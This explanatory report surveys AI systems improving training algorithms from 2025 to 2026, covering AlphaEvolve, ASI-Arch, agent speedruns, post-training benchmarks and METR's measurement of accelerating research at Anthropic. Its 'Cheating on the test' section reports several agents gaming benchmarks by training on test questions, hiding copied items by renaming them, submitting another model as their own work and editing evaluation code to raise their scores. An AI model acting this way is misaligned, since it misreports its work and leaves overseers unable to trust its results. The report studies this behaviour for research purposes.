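AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. The savings in Gemini's training came from a different discovery, which doesn't change how the numbers are multiplied.

Training consists largely of multiplying huge tables of numbers, or matrices. A *kernel* is a routine written for a particular kind of chip, and a matrix-multiplication kernel divides the matrices into tiles that the chip can process efficiently. The best tile size depends on the chip and the shapes of the matrices, and Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing it. AlphaEvolve evolved a new rule by timing candidates on real TPUs, using half of the matrix shapes the team had collected from the kernel's users. The team kept the other half to test the result.

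Novikov and colleagues report that the new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. They say AlphaEvolve did in days what had taken engineers several months, though Google DeepMind's accompanying announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says the engineers' work took weeks.

AlphaEvolve also found a rule for deciding which machine in Google's data centres should run a new job. Let c be the processing power the job needs divided by the machine's free processing power, and let m be the same ratio for memory. The scheduler favours machines with a high score:

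score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Suppose a job would use half of the free processing power on either of two machines. If it would also use half of the first machine's free memory but only a tenth of the second's, the first machine scores −3 and the second scores −5.8. The rule therefore favours machines whose free resources match the job's needs, which makes a machine less likely to run out of processing power while much of its memory is idle. Google found that the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of its computing capacity.

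Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve achieved a 32% speed-up for a kernel that computes attention in a model already in use. It also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit for a future TPU, although other design software independently found the same improvement.

### What a 1% saving is worth

If a kernel takes up a share f of training time and becomes s times as fast, the new training time as a fraction of the old one is

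1 − f + f/s

If the kernel runs 1.23 times as fast and total training time falls by 1%, the kernel originally took up about 5.3% of training time. If "23%" instead means that the kernel takes 23% less time, its original share was 4.3%. Google DeepMind gives the total saving as a round 1%, so the true share could be between about 2% and 8%. On the central estimate, even an infinitely fast kernel would save only about 5% of training time. A second speed-up of 23% would save another 0.8% of the original time, and a third would save 0.7%.

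A 1% saving is still valuable, since it is worth $3 million on a $300 million training run, but it is small compared with the overall pace of progress. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of three each year. Matching one year of that progress would take about 109 savings of 1%, drawn from many different parts of the system.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing TPUs. In two days, the system had also found better rules for what a cache (a small, fast memory) should discard, work that had previously taken people months. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers and improve the model's quality. This gain is far larger than Gemini's, but Google DeepMind does not say how well optimised Klarna's code was beforehand.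 Google DeepMind gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, and Google Cloud, which sells access to AlphaEvolve, quotes the original 23% and 1%.

All of these figures come from Google or its customers, but there is some outside evidence that the method works. *CodeEvolve* (2025), a similar open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems.

### ASI-Arch and the search for new architectures

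ASI-Arch, from researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other institutions, tried to improve the model's architecture itself, which a faster kernel leaves unchanged. The first version of the paper, in July 2025, compared the work to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and claimed 106 record-setting architectures and a "scaling law" for scientific discovery. The current version, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports 105 architectures and makes more modest claims.

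ASI-Arch searched for forms of *linear attention*. In a standard transformer, each token attends to every earlier one, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as much work in the attention step. Linear attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the work grows only tenfold. ASI-Arch started from DeltaNet, a linear-attention model designed by people.

Language models play three roles. The Researcher proposes an architecture and writes its code, using earlier results and about 150 notes on the research literature. It starts from one of the ten best designs so far and also receives four others from the top 50. Before training, two checks reject designs that are too similar to earlier ones or have obvious faults. The Engineer then trains the model and repairs code that fails, and the Analyzer writes up what the experiment suggests for later rounds.

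| Stage | Weights | Training text | Designs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion tokens | 1,773 |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion tokens | About 150 |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion tokens | 5 |

In the first stage, 1,350 designs beat DeltaNet. The 105 "state-of-the-art" architectures are those that passed the second stage, and only five of them went on to the final test. The best of the five averaged 52.01% on 14 tests, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, a strong human design. Xu and colleagues correctly describe its gain over DeltaNet as nearly three times Mamba2's, but both gains are less than one percentage point.

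Differences this small are hard to interpret because the comparison gives one score per model and no margin of error. Gated DeltaNet, another human design, scored 0.58 points below DeltaNet, and most of that gap came from one test.

The search seems to have partly overfitted to the tests that guided it. Its five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on those tests, but by only 0.29 points on six new ones. Commenters asked about overfitting in a Hacker News thread under the paper's original title, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*.

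The way ASI-Arch chose designs also makes its results harder to trust. It scored each design by averaging the improvement in prediction error, the improvement in test accuracy, and a language model's grade for qualities such as elegance and novelty. The first two flatten out as designs improve, so the grade had more influence later in the search. Xu and colleagues interpret the rising grades as a sign of better designs, but the search could also have been learning to produce whatever the language model grades highly.

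The evidence for the claimed scaling law was that the number of successful designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments. But a search that never improved would also produce linear growth if a constant share of its designs beat a fixed baseline.

The five finalist architectures also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 1.4 to 2 times as much memory. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so in the time the new designs needed, DeltaNet could have trained on 21% to 48% more. The experiment therefore doesn't establish a compute-equivalent gain. Even the final test used only about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a hundredth as many as the large 2023 training run in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues.

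Some of the evidence is more favourable. All five finalists predicted Wikipedia text better than DeltaNet did. ASI-Arch also turned its findings into general design rules and applied them to three other kinds of model with 340 million weights. Average scores rose by 2.05 points for one and by 0.35 and 0.14 for the others. ASI-Arch probably found some useful design ideas, but not 105 breakthroughs. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), a follow-up, more modestly describes the 105 as architectures that surpassed the DeltaNet baseline.

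### Exact checks and trained ones

AlphaEvolve's candidates were easier to evaluate than ASI-Arch's. A faster kernel only has to give the same output as the old one in less time, and a computer can check both quickly. The tiling rule could not change the intended calculation, because it only decided how to divide the work. For the attention kernel, AlphaEvolve compared each candidate's output with that of the original code on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

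The speed tests also ran on the kind of chip used for training, with matrix shapes that people needed, so the search didn't depend on gains in a small model carrying over to a large one. The scheduling rule was somewhat harder to evaluate. It was safe to use because it only ranked machines that could already run the job, but its benefit had to be estimated in a simulator until Google could measure it across its data centres.

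A new architecture has no correct output to match, because its purpose is to make the model learn something different. Researchers can judge it only by training a model that uses it, so they again face noisy results and gains that depend on scale. A new objective is even harder to judge, because it changes how training measures error. If an objective gives mistakes on common words half as much weight, the reported error falls even if the model has learned nothing new. Comparing two objectives therefore requires a separate measure of what the trained models can do.

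ASI-Arch's safeguards show how hard it is to trust the result of a training run. A faulty design can let a model see the tokens it is supposed to predict, which makes its error misleadingly low. ASI-Arch tested for this directly in the second stage and also discarded any design whose training error was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that such a low error was spurious. This rule would have rejected even a genuine improvement of that size.

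AlphaEvolve can also work with inexact checks, as its image-classifier example shows. Novikov and colleagues say that it can use about 100 hours of computing per candidate, which is enough to train a small model, but that evaluation would have the same weaknesses as any other proxy run. Chen and colleagues similarly found that the strongest demonstrations of self-improvement in the literature they surveyed came from systems whose results are easiest to verify.

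### How far the loop closed

People chose all of AlphaEvolve's targets, wrote the evaluation functions, supplied the starting programs and decided what to put into use. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts who spent many months finding the goals and constraints that would lead the system to valid solutions.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so Gemini helped speed up its own training. But the faster kernel didn't make Gemini more capable. If Google had used the 1% saving to train for longer, and the transformer curve from Gundlach and colleagues held at that scale, the reducible error would have fallen by about 0.09%. That would hardly help Gemini find the next speed-up. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that each round of feedback takes months. They suggest training future Gemini models to reproduce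 what AlphaEvolve achieves through search, which could improve the models' abilities directly. AlphaEvolve also saves engineering time, which may speed up research more than the 1% saving does.

Whether many small savings could add up to rapid progress depends on where algorithmic progress comes from. Genewein and colleagues attribute it largely to many incremental changes, which would suit a system that finds small improvements cheaply. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction attributes 88% of the progress to two changes, which suggests that such a system would miss most of it. Better evaluators alone might not be enough to find changes that large. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was already about eightfold in models with a few million weights, so a search at ASI-Arch's scale could have detected it if a model had proposed the transformer. But when Xu and colleagues had a language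 model classify the ideas in ASI-Arch's 105 successful designs, it classed only 6.6% as original. The rest came from published papers or the system's earlier experiments.

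## Agents that run training experiments, 2025–2026

In AlphaEvolve and ASI-Arch, a fixed program prompted language models for ideas and controlled how their answers were used. In 2025, researchers began letting the model run the whole loop. They give an agent some training code, a few chips and a goal. The agent edits the code, launches a run, reads the results, fixes any crashes and decides what to try next. Self-improvement through better training algorithms now takes this form, though so far mostly on small models. The agents have quickly become good at running experiments, but nearly all of their gains come from tuning and combining methods that people had already invented.

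### Reproducing known improvements

Much of this work uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a model the size of GPT-2 (124 million weights) on eight chips until its prediction error falls to 3.28. The fastest run wins, and contestants build on each other's code. Between June 2024 and May 2025, they cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3. The optimizer Muon came out of this competition. An entry can win in two ways, because

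training time = number of steps × time per step

A better optimizer or schedule reduces the number of steps, while faster code reduces the time each step takes.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turns the competition's history into 19 tasks. In each task, an agent gets the code behind one record and tries to match the next. The score is the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovers. If people cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent cuts it to 9, the agent scores 50%.

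Zhao and colleagues tested four models from early 2025, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and allowed each attempt up to 20 hours of training runs. Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20%. They then told the agents what the next improvement was, using pseudocode, a description and a short paper. With all three hints, o3-mini averaged 46% in its best setup.

The agents did even worse when they had to build on their own work. Starting from its own earlier code instead of the human record, o3-mini recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third. Any self-improvement loop has to build on its own work, since it has no human record to return to after each step.

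These results are now old. Anthropic notes that AI systems scored about 20% on another test of reproducing research results in 2024 and saturated it fifteen months later. The speedrunning benchmark also mainly tests reproduction, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent could have invented Muon.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, tried a simpler setup that he called autoresearch. The agent could edit one file of training code for a small language model, but not the data or the evaluation. The agent kept changes that lowered the model's error on text outside its training data.

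According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments in two days, about one every four minutes, and found 20 changes that improved training. The blog post *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) adds that the agent worked on a 12-layer model, and that the changes also helped a 24-layer one. The time to train the larger model to GPT-2's level fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The baseline was Karpathy's own code, which he had already tuned carefully.

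The test on the larger model matters because anyone who tries 700 changes will find some that look good by luck. The 11% cut in training time shows that the 20 changes helped as a group, but some may do nothing. The average cut per change was about 0.6%. Doubling the number of layers is also a small step compared with the jump from a proxy run to a frontier model, where many gains fade.

Most of the changes were adjustments to existing settings. For a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun. The agent borrowed from code other people had written there, and the time fell to 1.65 hours. Karpathy said the agent again did a lot of tuning but also added some new parts to the architecture, a few of which helped.

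### Ten thousand runs on one optimizer

Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds research tools, ran a much larger search on a version of the speedrun with a fixed model architecture and fixed data. Contestants can change only the optimizer, the starting weights and settings such as the schedule, and whoever reaches the target error in the fewest steps wins.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. In about two weeks, they did roughly 10,000 runs, using 14,000 hours of chip time. *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, Prime Intellect's archive of the runs, lists the starting points as 3,500 training steps for standard Muon and 3,225 for the best human entry. By the end, people had reached 2,990 steps, Codex 2,950 and Claude 2,930.

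Claude beat the human record by 2%, but most of its recipe came from human contestants, whose entries the agents could read. For its final version, Claude combined Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that another contestant had published during the competition, with an existing optimizer called SOAP for some of the weights, and tuned the settings of both. Claude found Contra-Muon only because Claude had stopped working and the researchers had to restart it, after which it checked the latest entries. Removing parts that no longer helped lowered the record by about 20 steps.

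Prime Intellect also tested directly for originality. In one phase, the agents could pursue an idea only if it passed a novelty check. They produced many ideas, but none improved on the baseline.

The researchers intervened about 100 times during the project, mostly to check progress, but sometimes to correct rule-breaking or move an agent off a method it was stuck on. The contest also counts only steps, so an optimizer that does more work per step can win without saving any time, and a 2% lead in steps is not the same as a 2% compute-equivalent gain.

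Three months later, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* repeated the test with 18 models and no internet access. Each of the 153 runs had eight chips, and the longest lasted more than a week. The agents started from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps, while the best result claimed by a human by then was 2,600.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Fewest steps | Length of best run | Share of the human gain |
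|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8% |

Two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after 24 hours, so the ranking of models with similar results is uncertain. Prime Intellect also extended only the best of several runs for each model. But the difference between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is far too large to be noise.

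Almost all the models found the same winning ideas, but they differed in how they ran experiments. Weaker models rejected a whole family of methods after one bad run, or took their own bugs as proof that an idea was wrong. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful method this way. Stronger models repeated borderline tests, removed parts that had stopped helping and retried ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it tried combining pairs of changes that had each made results worse alone. A late retest of this kind saved 31 steps.

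Some models also tried to save chip time by testing ideas in small simulations, with mixed results. Kimi K3 adjusted the constants in one of Muon's calculations until the result was almost mathematically exact. When it used the new constants in a real training run, the trained model's error was slightly higher than before.

Prime Intellect reports that no run produced a fundamentally new method. The company cannot tell whether this reflects a limit of the models or of the speedrun, which rewards many small gains. Results were less encouraging on a similar benchmark from the company Intology. Its agents had about 2.7 days on eight chips, also without internet access, and recovered less than 10% of the progress humans had made in five months.

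### Why 52 times faster is not 52 times better

Speed-ups on Anthropic's training-code task rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview. The gain looks much smaller on the optimizer speedrun, where Fable 5 took more than eight days to cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, a factor of 1.2.

The starting points explain part of this. Anthropic's figures depend on how slow its starting code was, while the speedrun agents began with a baseline that experts had already tuned. Prime Intellect also notes that Anthropic's test runs on CPUs rather than the AI chips used for large models.

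The two tasks also improve different things. Suppose a training script takes 1,000 steps of 52 seconds each. An engineer who removes wasted work might cut each step to one second, making the script 52 times faster. The resulting model is the same, and the gain applies only to that script. If a researcher instead finds an optimizer that needs only 900 steps, the script is just 1.1 times faster, but the method might help every model trained afterwards.

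There is also a limit to how much faster code can be made, and AI companies have already heavily optimized their most important code, so a 52-fold gain there is not possible. Speedups are also much easier to check, as with AlphaEvolve's kernels, whereas the speedrun agents needed eight full training runs to confirm a gain of even a few steps. The rise from 3-fold to 52-fold is good evidence that Claude became a much better performance engineer within a year, but weak evidence about whether it can find a better training algorithm.

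### Turning a base model into an assistant

Other researchers have tested agents on *post-training*, the stages of training that follow pretraining. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small base model, one H100 chip, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on one test. It used seven tests and four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion weights. The human baseline was the official assistant version of each model, which its developers had trained with far more compute.

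The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, while the official versions averaged 51.1%. The agent looks weaker still in the detailed scores, which the table compares with those of the untrained base models when given a few worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | Base model with examples | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
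| School mathematics | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Python coding | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| Health advice | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Creative writing | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |

Outside function calling, ten hours of training helped about as much as showing the base model some examples. Rank and colleagues explain that base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format, which simple fine-tuning can fix. They expect agents to reach about 30% this way, and think that going much further will take reinforcement learning, distillation or new methods.

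On a narrow target, though, an agent could do better than professional developers. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's models to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version, which also had to be good at many other things.

Later agents do better. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol trained one of the four base models to a score of 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for that model's official version. The agent's version did best on function calling, where it beat the official one, but was still far behind on creative writing.

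### Cheating on the test

Rank and colleagues told the agents not to train on the test questions, and most agents acknowledged the rule in their notes. A language model that checked each run for cheating still raised 23 flags. For example, MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions from the science test and repeated them ten times so that the model it was training would memorise them. Claude Opus 4.6 copied coding questions into its training data and, in one case, renamed the functions, which hid their origin. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training and submitted the official version of the model as its own work.

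Agents may have broken some rules because they forgot them. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's models to write training data. About five hours later, after several failed attempts, it used them for this. By then the rule had probably dropped out of its context. In an earlier version of the benchmark, an agent edited the evaluation code to raise its own score, much as H59 had done in EURISKO.

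Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents find more ways to cheat, but the evidence for a general link is weak. Claude Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no flags. The results may also depend on how easy it is to cheat. In its August test, Prime Intellect fixed the random seeds, locked the program that checked records and cut off the internet, because models in earlier runs had exploited loose rules. Hundreds of automated audits then found no cheating.

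### Agents that don't change their minds

*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of 1,338 PostTrainBench runs to find out why the agents fell short. It distinguishes a *strategy* (the training method, the source of the data and the order of the stages) from its *execution*, which includes settings, data formats and bug fixes. Agents were good at execution and improved on the base model in every test, although about a third of the runs never started any verifiable training.

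The agents changed strategy between consecutive training runs in only 74 of 3,557 cases (2.1%). The choice of strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually began by fine-tuning all of the model's weights, while Codex usually trained only a small set of added weights.

Keeping to one plan can make sense when there are only ten hours, so Lim and colleagues ran new experiments on a model with 1.7 billion weights to see whether the agents were making a mistake. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a journal for recording results, a library of training advice and a second agent to review its work. With this help, Claude closed 75% of the gap to the official version, up from 49% without it. But it followed all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. On the coding test, the reviewer kept recommending reinforcement learning, and Claude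 wrote the program for it but never ran it.

Lim and colleagues then had a person tell the agent, partway through a run, to switch to another strategy. The agent scored up to 17 points higher than when it continued on its own from the same point with the same remaining budget. So it was able to carry out a better plan but did not choose to. But the person may have picked a good moment and a good alternative, so the result doesn't show that agents would do better by switching more often on their own judgement.

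The experiment used an older model because, in early trials, the newer Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 either gave very different results from run to run or contaminated their training data, for example by training on the test.

### Longer loops with more structure

Several teams have tried to get around these weaknesses by organising the agents differently. A-Evolve-Training, which detected that its internal test had become misleading, is one of the largest examples. It first used separate agents for data, training and evaluation, but *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) reports that a simpler arrangement worked better. In each round, eight identical agents each did the whole job. One kept to the baseline to measure how much results varied by chance, and the other seven explored different directions. This forces some variety on the search, so it doesn't depend on one agent abandoning its plan.

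*EvoTrainer* (2026) describes a system that also rewrites the tools it uses to diagnose training problems. The system beat a human-designed reinforcement learning recipe by 4.39 points on a software engineering task. However, *AutoRL* (2026) notes that people still had to approve each training launch and each new version.

Both systems leave the agent's own model unchanged. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) generates many post-training tasks, records how agents work on them, and uses the records to train a model to do post-training. This is closer to recursive self-improvement because the model is learning how to train models.

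### AIDE² and the claim of recursion

In July 2026 the start-up Weco AI announced what it called the first experimental evidence of recursive self-improvement. Its system, AIDE², has two loops. The inner loop is a research agent that writes machine learning programs, tests them and improves the promising ones. The outer loop rewrites that agent's tools and instructions, tests each new version on a set of benchmarks and keeps the ones that score better. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), the outer loop produced a better agent in eight days than Weco's experts had built in two years of tuning by hand.

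If the result holds up, it is impressive engineering, and it improves an agent that does research. But the system changes the harness, not the weights, so it belongs to the context-based route. Beating the experts also doesn't show recursion. For that, the improved agent would have to take over the outer loop and find the next improvements faster than the old one did. AI Engineer describes an outer loop that works on the inner agent within fixed evaluation budgets. A fixed outer loop that keeps improving the inner agent is a successful search, like the one that produced Lion.

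The claim to be "first" is also doubtful. The Darwin Gödel Machine had already kept an archive of coding agents that modified their own code, though parts of its search process stayed fixed. EURISKO had permanently changed its own rules for making heuristics more than forty years earlier.

### Open questions and unpublished papers

All of the tests so far give the agent a number to improve, but in much of AI research, people first have to decide what to measure. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on this kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call *shadow evaluations*. They gave the agent the central question from a good paper that was not yet public, so it could not find the answer online. They then asked the paper's original authors, who had spent months on the same question, to review the result.

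They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how a model that works with data tables can detect when new data differ from the data it was given before. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of API credits to pay for use of the model, additional credits for chips, and full internet access.

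The original authors rejected both papers, giving the persona paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. One reviewer called the experimental choices "bizarre". The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Most of the project's collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix. The researchers also found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own.

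The agents had trouble testing those hypotheses. Each began with its most ambitious idea, tried it on a small or artificial dataset and dropped it when the result was poor. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their API credits unspent.

The agents also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same problems as the human experts. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again with a better design. This suggests that models may be better at judging research than at doing it. If so, developers could use the reviews as a training signal. But since both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewer recognises good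 work or rejects everything.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures, so the model and harness probably don't explain them. Neither question was about improving a training algorithm, so the result is only indirect evidence about the algorithmic route.

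### Tuning, engineering and new ideas

These studies used different models, tasks and budgets, but their findings on where agents are strong are surprisingly similar. Agents can now do the engineering for a small training experiment, and the best agents tune a training recipe about as well as a community of enthusiasts. They improved quickly at both. In Prime Intellect's August test, GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap to the human record, while the newer Fable 5 closed 82%.

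Agents have shown much less sign of progress on new ideas. In May, agents that were required to be original found nothing that worked. In August, much stronger agents got much better results, but with the same kinds of techniques. None of the 153 runs produced a new method, though at least one might have if originality had improved along with skill at tuning.

One likely reason is that a new method usually looks bad until someone finds the right settings for it. In Prime Intellect's first search, the agents tested SOAP, often without retuning the basic settings, and dropped it. Two sessions later, SOAP was part of both agents' best recipes. The agents in the shadow evaluations similarly rejected their best hypotheses. An agent that trusts early results too much will do badly at work that needs patience but well at tuning, where the next small test is usually informative.

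This may be easier to fix than a lack of imagination. The strongest agents in August already retested failed ideas more often than the weaker ones did. Developers could also require an agent to spend part of its budget on a second strategy, as A-Evolve-Training does by sending seven agents in different directions. It is harder to explain this way why the May agents failed under the novelty rule, because they had many ideas but could not make any of them work.

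It is also unclear how much originality the algorithmic route needs. Most human entries in the speedrun also combine and adjust known methods, and inventions like Muon are rare. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of the companies' progress depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined scores. They cite OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. That kind of work needs little invention, so if it makes up most of what AI companies do, agents could speed up research considerably before they have important ideas of their own.

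## Whether the algorithmic loop is speeding itself up, 2025–2026

By November 2026 there was outside evidence of a speed-up at one company, Anthropic, whose models were improving about twice as fast as before. This evidence doesn't show whether the speed-up is reinforcing itself. A company that uses AI to do twice as much research may keep accelerating, or it may slow down again as discoveries get harder, and the two outcomes can look alike for the first year.

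### What AI companies report

Anthropic's figure of more than 80% of code written by Claude counts code merged into the company's codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. A search for a better optimizer, for example, can produce thousands of lines of code without finding one.

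In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a measure closer to research itself, the R&D Automation Index. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the index rates research tasks on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no person in the loop). At AL3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" under supervision, and Anthropic's claim that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work refers to this level. In August, Claude reached at least AL3 for more than 90% of the work, but AL5 for none. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard way to measure this, and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

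Even if we knew exactly what share of the work AI does, we could not infer the speed of progress from it. Suppose a project has 100 equally long tasks that must be done one after another, and AI does 26 of them instantly. The project still takes 74% as long as before, so it is about 1.35 times as fast. If the remaining tasks include a long wait for a training run, AI could lead most of the work and hardly shorten the project.

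OpenAI has instead reported an input, the share of its research compute that goes to internal coding models. Cunningham and colleagues quote its July 2026 statement that this share had grown 100-fold in six months. That suggests OpenAI's researchers find the models useful, but a company can also devote a lot of compute to something that brings modest gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

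Companies also ask their staff how much AI speeds up their work. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. People can misjudge how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers did some of their normal tasks with AI tools and others without. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster, according to IBM's Japanese-language article *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？*. The tools were much weaker than those of 2026, so the slowdown is out of date. The programmers' misjudgement is still relevant, because a better model doesn't make its users better at estimating how long a task would have taken without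 it.

The same problem came up when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of the risks from automated research. METR concluded that the staff survey in the assessment provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

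### An outside measurement at Anthropic

METR then spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 inside Anthropic. Its researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute and spending on agents, and they interviewed about 15 staff. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the resulting report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. It found that Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for uncertainty that the statistics don't capture, METR would not be surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

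METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times its earlier level. Staff told METR that this came mainly from AI assisting people, not working by itself.

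This is much better evidence than the company's own figures, but it has gaps. The acceleration is clear only when METR includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could be read as showing steady progress with a single jump at Mythos. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, so the trend depends on a few recent data points. METR also warns that the index favours tasks with easily checked answers, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

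Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information to take out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal, writing that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions but thought it "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own team had some disagreements too.

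The result was higher than many people expected. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's estimates had been getting closer, from at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before the METR report, to about 1.7 in the later card for Haiku 5.5. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

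### When a speed-up feeds itself

Anthropic's doubled pace doesn't by itself show self-sustaining acceleration, because the company's outside inputs did not stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues work out what such an acceleration requires. They begin with a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, and let R be research effort, which combines people, AI systems and experimental compute into one number. In the model,

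growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

where λ measures how much extra effort helps and β measures how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises. If both are 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace, while doubling the efficiency already achieved halves it. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found that steady progress takes more and more research effort, which implies that β is above zero.

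AI adds a path from efficiency back to effort. More efficient training produces a more capable model, and a more capable model contributes more research. Suppose that a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by k per cent, and that each 1% of capability raises research effort by h per cent. For a small change, the 1% rise in efficiency then has two effects on the pace:

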